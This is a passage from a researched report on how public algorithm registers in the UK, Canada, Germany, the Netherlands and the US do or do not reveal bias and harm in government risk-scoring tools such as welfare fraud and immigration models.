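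Parliament got the figures from DWP sooner. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, drew on the charity's evidence to conclude that DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. In response, DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias, as the charity reports in *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*. In July 2025 it published a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covering requests from April 2024 to March 2025. For each group, DWP calculated how likely the model was to refer a request and how likely an official was then to refuse it. It divided each figure by that of a comparison group, so 1 means no difference.

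| Group | Compared with | Referral by the model | Refusal after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP counts a referral as correct when officials refuse the request. By that measure, the model works badly for people aged 55 to 65. It refers them nearly three times as often, but officials refuse a much smaller share of their referred requests. The results were even worse for people aged 66 and over, with ratios of 49 for referral and 0.23 for refusal, but this group made up only 0.1% of the data.

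Honest claimants who are not UK nationals are more likely to be checked than those who are, although officials refuse about the same share of referred requests from both groups. Suppose the model refers 10 of every 1,000 requests from UK nationals, and officials approve 6 of those 10. With DWP's ratios, the model would refer about 23 of every 1,000 requests from other nationals, and officials would approve about 14, so more than twice as many people with acceptable requests would be checked. DWP puts the median delay for approved requests at one day, so the typical harm is small, although some people may have waited much longer. The statistics would also count an official's wrongful refusal as a success for the model.

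The Public Law Project had described the system as discriminating against people with disabilities. Neither the charity nor its critics could settle the matter, because the earlier redactions hid whether people who reported an illness were more or less likely to be referred. The 2025 figures show that they were much less likely to be referred. This doesn't prove the charity wrong, since the two analyses cover different periods and DWP warns that illness is not the same as disability. Too few claimants had answered DWP's equality questions for the 2025 assessment to measure any protected characteristic except age.

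DWP decided to keep using the model and retrain it. The entry it put on the register five months later, also called *Universal Credit Advances Model*, contains none of the ratios. Under both "Impact assessments" and "Risks and mitigations", DWP wrote that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination, and it linked to the assessment under the first. Citing section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement, it withheld 17 fields, including the model's name and version, how often DWP uses it and almost everything about the training data. Without the version, a reader can't tell whether the entry describes the model before or after retraining.

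Some of the missing facts have come out elsewhere. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained internal documents and reported in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model scores almost a million requests a year and that DWP had gone to court to keep some details secret. In the register entry, DWP says the model helped to more than halve estimated fraud in advances. In a letter to the Public Accounts Committee, DWP put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that officials refused, though it argued that its controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud. Without the number of referrals, an outsider can't work out what share of them officials refused.

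The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into whether the model discriminates by nationality and closed the matter without further action in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). It relied mostly on classified information and a site visit, but listed the register entry among its other assurances. DWP had satisfied the IMA that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. A model can still refer non-UK nationals more often if it uses other facts that are more common among them, so that finding doesn't explain the 2.27. The IMA may have seen evidence that explains it, but the public can't check that evidence.

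The British record has advantages over an Australian statement. Under the Australian rules, DWP could have truthfully written that it uses AI to detect fraud and that people make all the decisions, without identifying the model. The British record names the tool and the responsible team, explains how a request reaches an official and links directly to the assessment. If DWP had published it in 2022, the Public Law Project would have known what to ask for, but would still have needed the results for each group, because the template does not require them.

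### What registers in other countries ask for

An OECD survey cited by Das and Guha found that governments used AI in 35 of 36 countries, but only three had a mandatory list of uses and another ten had a voluntary one. Das and Guha compared the existing registers against 23 possible fields. Nearly all registers describe the tool, its type of technology and whether it is planned, in use or retired. Fields for appeals, risks and outside evaluation are rare, as the opening section described, and only the French and Dutch registers have a field for the legal basis.

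Those counts seem too low for the UK. The comparison lists no UK field for appeals or risks, but DWP's entry has fields headed "Appeals and review" and "Risks and mitigations". Das and Guha may have used the summary data behind the register's search page instead of the full records. That would also explain why British records scored almost 100% for completeness even though DWP had withheld so much of one. These fields are probably a little more common than the comparison suggests, but they don't guarantee a useful answer. Under appeals, DWP wrote only that claimants can appeal against a payment decision in the usual way.

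Das and Guha distinguish between fields that a register lacks and fields that agencies leave empty. Someone who looks only at a register's design can easily miss the second problem. The US inventory has fields for 21 of the 23 kinds of information, but agencies fill in only 55% of them on average. Argentina's register has fields for five, and agencies fill in all of them.

Germany has the same problem with empty fields. Its federal platform, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities"), opened in January 2025 with 46 systems in use and had 115 by May 2026, plus 205 in planning or retirement. Agencies decide for themselves whether to take part. Peljto and colleagues turned a proposal for a national register into a checklist and compared the platform with it. The platform has fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were empty for every system the researchers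 analysed, and nobody had given a reason. Entries include a risk class but no detail on how the agency arrived at it, and citizens have no good way to report a problem with an entry. Peljto and colleagues conclude that the platform mainly helps agencies learn from one another. As external auditors, they could not see how the platform checks submissions, so they marked such checklist items as inaccessible rather than as failures.

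### Tools missing from the list

Das and Guha compared several national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection of government technology projects, to see how far different lists for one country agree. They used names, organisations, dates and descriptions to generate 490 possible matches across all their sources, then checked each by hand and accepted 81. The six British matches cover less than 5% of either list. France had 17 matches between lists of 120 and 80 entries, and the Netherlands had only nine between lists of 1,507 and 168. The overlap was greatest for Norway, where 48 of the 65 projects in the European collection were also on the national register.

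Differences in naming and units may explain some of the gap, and the European collection includes many pilots. But the overlap is so small that a journalist who searched only one of the British lists would probably miss a lot, and would have trouble matching entries across the two.

Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, and it is much broader than the UK's. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems on it, which came from 42 of the federal government's more than 200 organisations. About 86% of the systems are for government staff, and many are chatbots, search tools or aids to drafting and translation. About 44% were still in development. With a broad register, agencies don't have to decide which tools have a significant influence on the public, but readers have to find the few that could do serious harm among hundreds of office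 aids.

One of those few is a border agency tool called Fuzzy Search, or SSAName3, which flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system on the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags, so a reader can't tell whether a flag is advice or automatically leads to a search. Das and colleagues also found few completed impact assessments, which Canadian rules require for automated decision systems. They cite a separate count that found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated government tools. Their study covers what agencies wrote, not how the tools perform, so it can't show whether officers misuse the flags.

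The register also has no entry under the name Chinook, a tool that Canada's immigration department uses to process applications for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. Researchers had raised concerns about Chinook for years. The department may have left it out or listed it under another name, and an applicant who searches for "Chinook" cannot tell which.

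## The Dutch algorithm register and welfare risk scoring

Dutch authorities have scored benefit recipients for fraud risk for more than twenty years, and some of the failures are known in great detail. The Netherlands also has one of the largest public registers of government algorithms, so it is a good place to check whether a register entry could have revealed the harm.

### The childcare benefits scandal

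Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. The tax office, which paid the benefit, used a machine learning model to score the risk that something was wrong with a claim, and officials examined the claims with high scores. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigates such systems, notes that the Dutch data protection authority and the press criticised the model for using claimants' income and whether they were Dutch nationals.

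Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The tax office often demanded the full benefit back over a small paperwork mistake. Families went into debt, some fell into poverty, and the government resigned in January 2021.

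Most of the people who exposed this started from the families, not the model. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, represented parents in Eindhoven whose benefits the tax office had stopped in 2014 because it suspected their childminding agency. The National Ombudsman criticised their treatment in a 2017 report. Reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws pursued the story, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers. In a 2017 internal memo, the tax office's own legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, recommended compensating the parents, but the memo only became public in 2020.

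A register entry on the risk model might have helped with part of this. If the tax office had listed nationality among the inputs, someone could have challenged its use years earlier. But Lighthouse Reports says the extent of the model's role is still unclear. An entry on the model also would not have covered the selection of the Eindhoven parents or the demands for full repayment. Officials picked those parents because of their childcare agency, not a risk score, and the repayment demands came from how the tax office applied the law.

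### How reporters took Rotterdam's model apart

In 2017 Rotterdam began using a model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. It ran these through 500 decision trees, which are chains of questions such as whether the person is a woman. Each tree was built to correct the errors of the trees before it, and together they produced a score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked the city's roughly 30,000 recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest each year. An investigation could mean a check of bank statements or a home visit, and someone could lose their benefits over a small error.

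To test such a model properly, the reporters needed its code, the trained model file and its training data. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), published with WIRED, describes more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code. It also provided the list of variables, its own evaluations of the model and its handbook for data scientists. The reporters obtained the model file only after about another year and the prospect of a court case.

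Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page of charts showing the distribution of each variable. When the reporters opened the page's source code, they found the real data behind the charts, with one row per person but no names or postcodes. The city later said this "should not have happened". Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, writes that six years passed between the model's first use and a full public account of how it worked, and attributes the last step to luck.

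The reporters ran two kinds of test, treating the top 10% of scores as "high risk", as the city's own code did. The simpler test compared how often the model flagged different groups. Parity between women and men, for example, means that the model flags the same share of each. But women and men in the data may also differ in age or income, so the second test held everything except gender constant. The reporters made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and scored both.

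When the reporters changed only gender, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. When they changed only the language variables, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. Parents were about 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall, but when the reporters turned everyone into a parent of one child, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from things that go along with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. When the reporters combined characteristics, an invented migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

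The model was also not very accurate. Rotterdam's evaluation found it 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. Random checks found some breach of the rules, deliberate or not, in about 21% of cases, so the rate among people the model flagged may have been about 32%. Margaret Mitchell, who had led the work on model cards, reviewed the model's performance curve and called it "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh, but on these figures about two thirds of the people flagged would have broken no rules. Age was the most important variable, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample.

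The reporters never got the outcomes of the investigations, so their tests could show that the model flagged women more often, but not that it wrongly flagged them more often. They also had to use the training data, in which about half the people had broken a rule, and they tested only the version in use in 2020 and 2021.

According to a WIRED story republished by the Pulitzer Center, Rotterdam had already paused the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that residents couldn't tell whether it had flagged them and that some of the data could bias the results. Rotterdam's Court of Audit had named fluency in Dutch as one such variable. An official had meanwhile told the broadcaster VPRO that there was "no bias in both the input and output".

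The national register opened in 2022, too late for this model. An entry listing the variables could have prompted the auditors' objection to language, which didn't depend on test results. An entry would not have contained the ratios unless the city had calculated them. Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether the model selected too many people of one gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had not used the script. The city said similar internal checks later found bias that it could not remove.

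### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to learn from these failures. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which new welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find a real problem in a larger share of them. It chose a type of model whose workings people can follow fairly easily, and limited it to 15 variables, leaving out age, gender and nationality. It also consulted a council of benefit recipients and advocates, who told the city in March 2022 to abandon the experiment. They argued that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

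When Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for documents, code and data in 2023, the city complied at once. Privacy law prevented it from sharing records on individual applicants, so the reporters designed tests that the city ran on its own computers, and the city returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that this arrangement required trust. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, though the reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures.

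The results for the first version of the model depend heavily on what one counts:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, as a share of those whose applications were sound | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

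The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests the reverse. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applications in this data needed investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch ones. When groups differ in this way, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

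The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. It did the opposite for sound applications. The first version had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones, and the new version nearly removed that gap. The city had also tested its caseworkers, which is rare, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

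In mid-2023 the city used the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It sent more people to investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications with real problems. Lighthouse Reports suggests the city had set the threshold for flagging too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not why the bias changed direction. In a pilot of this size, chance may explain some of the change in bias. The reporters also found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often, which the city hadn't checked.

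In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot because he concluded that a biased algorithm would be very hard to justify. The Pulitzer Center reports that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

Unlike the two earlier models, Smart Check had a register entry, which the city submitted in spring 2023. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* is the current version, in an automatic English translation. It describes the tool's purpose, the broad types of data it used and the three employees who would handle a flagged application before any decision. It lists the tool as out of use, with an end date of September 2023, but still says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process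 does and picks out applications better than staff. Both statements matched the tests before the pilot, but the pilot contradicted them. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after it stopped the project, and it still doesn't mention the results.

A reader of this entry would conclude that Smart Check had been fairer than the caseworkers. Amsterdam measured the pilot figures, and outsiders learned the details through a records request. The city could have reported the figures in the existing fields, which it had already used to describe bias and accuracy.

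### What the national register asks for

The Dutch register calls its unit an algorithm, but an entry like Smart Check's describes a tool and how staff use it. The fields include the tool's goal, its legal basis, the reasons for using it, human intervention, risk management, impact assessments, data and technical design. Organisations sort their entries into three categories. The first is for AI classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The second is for other algorithms that directly affect people or businesses. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2025), a letter from the infrastructure minister to the lower house of parliament, calls these "impactful". The third is for anything else an organisation chooses to publish. Simple rule-based software can therefore appear in the register if it affects people.

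No Dutch law specifically requires organisations to use the register. Parliament asked the government to consider one, and the state secretary for digitalisation, Eddie van Marum, replied in September 2025 that it was too early. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), he said he preferred to develop standards that independent auditors could check, and to have organisations answer to their own elected councils. Ministries had promised to register their high-risk systems by the end of 2025.

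The register has grown quickly, although registration is not legally required. It had 675 entries at the start of 2025, when Amsterdam's own register merged into it, and 1,000 by that September. By April 2026 it had more than 1,300, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), and the government aims for 1,600 by the end of the year. It is not known what share of all government algorithms this represents. Van Marum asked the government's audit service to check the quality and completeness of the entries, but the interior ministry had not yet used the findings when Digital Government published its figures.

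Fraud models are among the easiest algorithms to leave out of the register. According to a government letter published by the Tweede Kamer, organisations may withhold an algorithm that selects people for checks, or publish it without its risk indicators, if fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection. They must be able to justify the exception. This concern is reasonable for some indicators, such as an unusual pattern of payments, but much weaker for age or fluency in Dutch, which people can't easily change to fool a model. Age and fluency were the variables that raised objections in Rotterdam.

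Nieuwenhuizen called registers a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" and saw their main benefit inside the agencies that fill them in. Smart Check suggests a limit to that benefit. The city examined the model carefully, but the register played little part in this, and nothing made the city return to the entry when the findings changed.

### Mapping a welfare tool from its entry

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tested how much outsiders could learn from an entry on a tool in use. They chose Avola, which caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city use to check whether someone qualifies for welfare. Avola doesn't learn from data. It applies the written rules on eligibility, which legal experts have checked after their conversion into software.

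The researchers mapped everything the city's register revealed about Avola, plus some parts they knew of from other public documents. In two workshops, two municipal employees, two people from ombudsman offices and two from civil society groups corrected and expanded the map. The employees added the politicians who commission and approve such tools. The civil society staff added other places to complain, and asked whether the risk assessments applied to the version in use. The ombudsman staff added the least and were more interested in what happens to a citizen than in how the system works. One of them said that the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power".

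The researchers then used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from industrial safety, to work out how things could go wrong. The method starts with a loss to prevent, such as the wrongful denial of benefits. Analysts map who controls what, look for actions that could be unsafe, and trace how these could lead to the loss. In one scenario, Avola receives outdated personal data and wrongly finds that an applicant doesn't qualify. The caseworker trusts the result because the software "just" applies the law, and might also have to justify any disagreement to a supervisor. The applicant loses the benefit, and if the city handles each complaint separately, nobody notices that the same error keeps happening.

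This scenario does not establish that Avola wrongly denied anyone benefits. The study found no evidence of rights violations, and only six people took part in the mapping. But the scenario does show what the entry lacked. The city wrote that caseworkers make the final decision, but did not describe the conditions in which they do so. It also said it had assessed data protection and human rights, but did not give the results. The researchers obtained the human rights assessment from the city. In it, officials answered a question about error measures by writing that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them, so an ombudsman who obtained the document would still not have an error rate.

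### "Dutch Comfort" and the case for a starting point

The best-known criticism of Dutch registers predates the national register. *Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021) responded to the philosopher Luciano Floridi's praise for the new registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki. The two registers then had eight entries in total, none of them on welfare or policing. Amsterdam's entry on a camera system for monitoring crowds did not mention that the police were testing facial recognition in the same places. The city had also removed two entries from the register's main page within a few months, for unclear reasons.

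Cath and Jansen's deeper objection is that a register can make the use of AI seem normal before anyone has debated whether a city should use it at all. A list of harmless tools can reassure people while dangerous ones go unlisted, which they call "ethics theater". They point to SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud that campaigners and a trade union defeated in court in 2020, even though the government had revealed little about how it worked. Given that secrecy, they doubted that such a system would ever have appeared on a register.

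They were too pessimistic about what would get onto the registers, since Smart Check and Avola, both welfare tools, have entries. But the exception for fraud models allows the kind of omission they feared. Amsterdam's council members learned about Smart Check only after years of work on it, in the month the pilot was originally due to begin. By then the city was presenting a finished plan, and the register entry came too late to start a debate about whether to build the tool.

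Supporters see the register as a way to open further scrutiny. Suzie Kewal, who heads AI and algorithm policy at the interior ministry, told Digital Government that registration is "just the starting point" for discussing risks and safeguards, and that regulators can use it to begin an investigation. It can also help outsiders request records. Lighthouse Reports had to write to governments across Europe to find one that would share its model. With an entry like Smart Check's, a reporter would know which city to ask and could request the human rights assessment by name.

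The argument is sensible, but these cases provide little evidence for it. Nobody found Rotterdam's model through a register. Lighthouse Reports dates its request to Amsterdam to January 2023 in one passage and to that spring in another, so it probably sent the request before Smart Check's entry appeared, or at about the same time. The civil society staff in de Troya and colleagues' workshops also expected experts to use records requests far more than citizens would.

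People who know what to ask for may still not get an answer. Feathers reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, obtained government contracts for Fraudcaster, a fraud-detection product. The contracts listed tests the supplier had to carry out. When the group requested the results, the agencies stalled or said the results were confidential.

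## The US federal inventory: one record per use case

US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since an executive order of December 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes this history in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, sets the questions each year and combines the agencies' answers in one public file. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to report, and other agencies can leave out national security systems and most research.

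The inventory has one entry per use case, so the immigration office's ranking in the invented example should have its own entry. For the riskiest uses, agencies also have to answer questions about testing, monitoring and appeals.

### Twenty tasks that need no entry

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to advance an agency's mission and services, improve its decisions or give the public a particular benefit. Agencies still have to judge how much one scenario covers. OMB tells them to include a use when in doubt, and they can't withhold one to hide a violation of the law or avoid embarrassment.

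The same guidance exempts 20 common tasks from individual reporting when an agency does them with commercial software. They include writing first drafts, summarising long reports, sorting incoming email, generating code and unlocking phones by facial recognition. The agency can certify each task once, however many of its offices do it. OMB says AI is now so common in office products that it would be "impracticable to require individualized reporting for all instances". Any use the agency considers high-impact still needs its own entry.

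OMB is right that hundreds of entries on meeting notes would make the few that matter hard to find, as Canada's register shows. But a certification contains very little. In the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), a row for sorting email contains only the task, a "Y", the product name "M365 Copilot" and a range of 1 to 100 users.

*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026), a study by some of the researchers who analysed Canada's register, examined what was lost in this change. In the 2025 file of certifications, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but the file has no questions about what data staff put into Copilot or who checks the results. In 2024, agencies had reported common commercial tasks as individual entries. The new format did produce a fuller list of which agencies use AI for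 which tasks. About 87% of agencies reported using AI to summarise long reports, up from 39% a year earlier, though part of that rise probably came from replacing a form with a yes-or-no question.

Copilot still appears in individual entries. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counted 102 that involve some version of it. Two of these, at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, were high-impact for a time. A product's name is therefore not enough to decide whether a use deserves its own record. In the invented example, the tax office could probably have certified its letters as "first drafts" along with every other draft it writes, and readers of the certification would not have learned that taxpayers were receiving payment deadlines from an AI system.

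### Three releases and few identifiers

Each inventory entry had 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. Das and colleagues counted 710 entries in the first year, 2,133 in the second and 3,611 in the third. These totals are a poor guide to how fast the government is adopting AI. NASA reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but its spokeswoman attributed the jump to a change in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Government Executive put the overall increase at 105% instead of 70% because it started from a 2024 total of 1,757, not the final 2,133. The entries also leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team set up in 2025, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026)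 by Brookings, a think tank.

OMB also changed the questions. In 2024 it asked agencies with high-risk uses what they had done to detect and reduce differences in a model's performance between demographic groups. It also asked whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, and whether people could choose a human instead. In 2025 it dropped all three questions and added ones about staff training and fail-safes. An overseer of Rotterdam's welfare model would have wanted an answer to the question about group differences. Even in 2024, an agency could answer that question by describing its steps without giving any rates.

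Neither version collects data on how many people a use affects or how often the AI is wrong. The nearest thing to a denominator is in the certifications of office software, where some agencies estimate the number of licences. These estimates count the staff who have the software, so they don't show how many members of the public its use affects.

Following one use from year to year requires a stable identifier. Agencies assign one to each use case for OMB, but OMB lets them delete that column from the files they publish. The combined file for 2024 has no identifiers, and 704 of the 2025 entries lack one, so Das and colleagues had to match entries across years themselves. They first matched entries with identical identifiers or titles, or where one title began with the other. They then scored every possible pair of the remaining entries on the similarity of their titles, descriptions and offices,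 and an algorithm proposed the best match for each entry. One researcher reviewed the pairs with high scores. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" were accepted as the same use, but "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" were not.

This produced 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025, or about 62% of the 2024 entries. The other 800 uses may have ended, or agencies may have renamed, merged or split them. An outsider can't tell which, and the matches depend on thresholds the researchers chose.

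### Leaving the top category

OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 reserves its strictest rules for high-impact AI. Under the definition quoted in the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a use is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as people's rights, safety or access to public services. Agencies have to answer questions about testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals only for deployed high-impact uses. If an agency moves a use out of that category, it no longer has to answer these questions for that use.

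The high-impact category replaced two older ones, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". Das and colleagues matched 272 uses that had been in either of these in 2024, and 44 of them, about one in six, were no longer classed as high-impact in 2025. Agencies moved 16 of these to a new class for uses that they presume to be high-impact but decide are not, a decision they must justify. They moved the other 28 to "not high-impact", which requires no justification, and 18 of those entries gave none.

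Brookings did its own matching by agency and name and got almost the same result. In its count, 85% of the uses kept the top classification and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Some of the 32 help FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. Because two separate attempts agree, the finding is unlikely to be an artefact of bad matching.

It is less clear why agencies downgraded these uses. Brookings describes the old test as covering AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which is broader than being the principal basis for it. But Das and colleagues note that the 2024 definition also used the words "principal basis", so the new memorandum may have changed how agencies read the definition more than it changed the wording. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies,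 told FedScoop that "principal basis" makes little technical sense because such systems usually inform a person who then decides. Friedler thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

The written justifications don't help much. All 32 Justice Department entries in the new class used the same sentence, which restated the definition. One entry covered LexisNexis Accurint. The year before, the department had described the tool's outputs in identical words but classified it as rights-impacting. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was more specific about ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir. According to FedScoop, DHS said the outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for decisions. That may be true of any legal decision about a person, but an address can still determine which homes officers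 visit.

The same difficulty affects tools that rank cases. The Social Security Administration has a model that picks out disability claims likely to succeed so that staff can decide them quickly. People whose claims it doesn't pick may wait longer, although an official makes every decision. Das and colleagues found that agencies classified almost half of such triage tools as high-impact. The invented immigration office could plausibly have classified its ranking as not high-impact.

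PATTERN, which scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, is a clear example of one tool classified in two ways. The Justice Department had two entries for it in 2024, both rights-impacting, and two again in 2025. In 2025 the Office of Justice Programs, which funds research and grants, classified its entry as high-impact, while the Federal Bureau of Prisons, which holds the prisoners, did not.

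An inventory of use cases can legitimately classify one tool in two ways, because the same score could be harmless in a research project and serious in a prison. But here both entries describe the same output, and the classifications seem to be reversed. A prisoner's lawyer who found only the Bureau's entry would have no reason to expect answers about appeals, and might not realise that another part of the department considered the tool high-impact.

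### Blank answers and the April 2026 deadline

Agencies didn't always answer the questions for uses in the top category either. In 2025, they left the question on potential impacts blank for 102 (44.9%) of their deployed high-impact uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounted for 94 of these. Brookings looked at all the required safeguards and found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked at least some information.

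Timing explains part of this. Agencies had to publish their inventories by 28 January 2026, but had until 3 April to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI. VA later filled in the missing fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or into retirement, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Those 94 uses would account for all of VA's blanks. The combined file that Das and colleagues downloaded from OMB in April still had the blanks, so a researcher who relied on it could blame VA for a gap it had since closed.

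FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. The Labor Department reported that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no update. The Energy Department had reclassified the two Copilot uses at Oak Ridge as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency had done the same with a records system. These decisions may well be correct, since few people's rights depend on how a laboratory uses Copilot. But reclassifying a tool is much easier than testing it or switching it off, and the deadline gave agencies a reason to reclassify.

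An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular use, but must then publish a summary of the reasons. FedScoop found hardly any waivers in April. They may become more important at DHS. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that a new policy there lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement it contains, including a ban on a use.

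To separate missing answers from changes in the rules, Das and colleagues looked only at uses that had to answer the same question in both 2024 and 2025. Two departments dominated the results:

| Question | Uses required to answer in both years | New answers in 2025 | New answers from Justice | Answers lost in 2025 | Answers lost by VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data the AI uses | 548 | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |
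| Whether it involves personal data | 485 | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| Whether it has a security authorisation | 548 | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |

The Justice Department left the question on personal data blank for every use case in 2024 and answered it for every use case in 2025. VA did nearly the opposite. An overall completion rate would hide both changes, which seem to have little to do with the tools themselves and probably came from decisions at each department about how to fill in the form.

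The losses can still matter a lot for a particular tool. VA calculates a Care Assessment Needs Score from patients' records. In 2024 it listed the model's inputs, which included race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status, and described the medical data in some detail. In 2025 it left these questions blank. There is no sign that the model had changed, but an auditor who wanted to check it for racial bias would have to know that the older file exists.

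### The Hurricane Score

Das and colleagues compare the inventory to a palimpsest, a manuscript scraped and written over, with traces of the older text still visible. The entry on the Hurricane Score fits the comparison well. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, used this tool to score people from one to five while they lived in the community and the government processed their cases. A high score meant that the person seemed more likely to abscond. DHS acknowledged that a wrong score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements.

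In its 2024 entry, DHS identified two problems, false positives and bias, and said it addressed them by monitoring the model's performance and analysing errors during testing. It listed country of origin among the demographic facts the model used. It also reported an established process for contesting results.

A year later, DHS had changed the entry without explanation. The agency mentioned false positives but not bias, described the score as "one of many factors" in managing a case, and no longer listed country of origin. It had previously reported a way to contest the result, but now wrote that the law precluded an appeal.

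ICE may have rebuilt the model without country of origin, or a different official may have filled in the form. The new answer on appeals is harder to explain as a change in wording. Either the law or the process changed, or one of the two answers was misleading. A lawyer whose client was under strict supervision would want to know which answer applied when ICE calculated the score, but would have to find both files to discover the contradiction.

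In July 2026 DHS posted an updated inventory that listed the tool as retired. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that ICE first deployed it in February 2019. DHS didn't respond to FedScoop's request for comment before publication. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies the inventories at Brookings, could only guess that the score had not helped ICE as intended.

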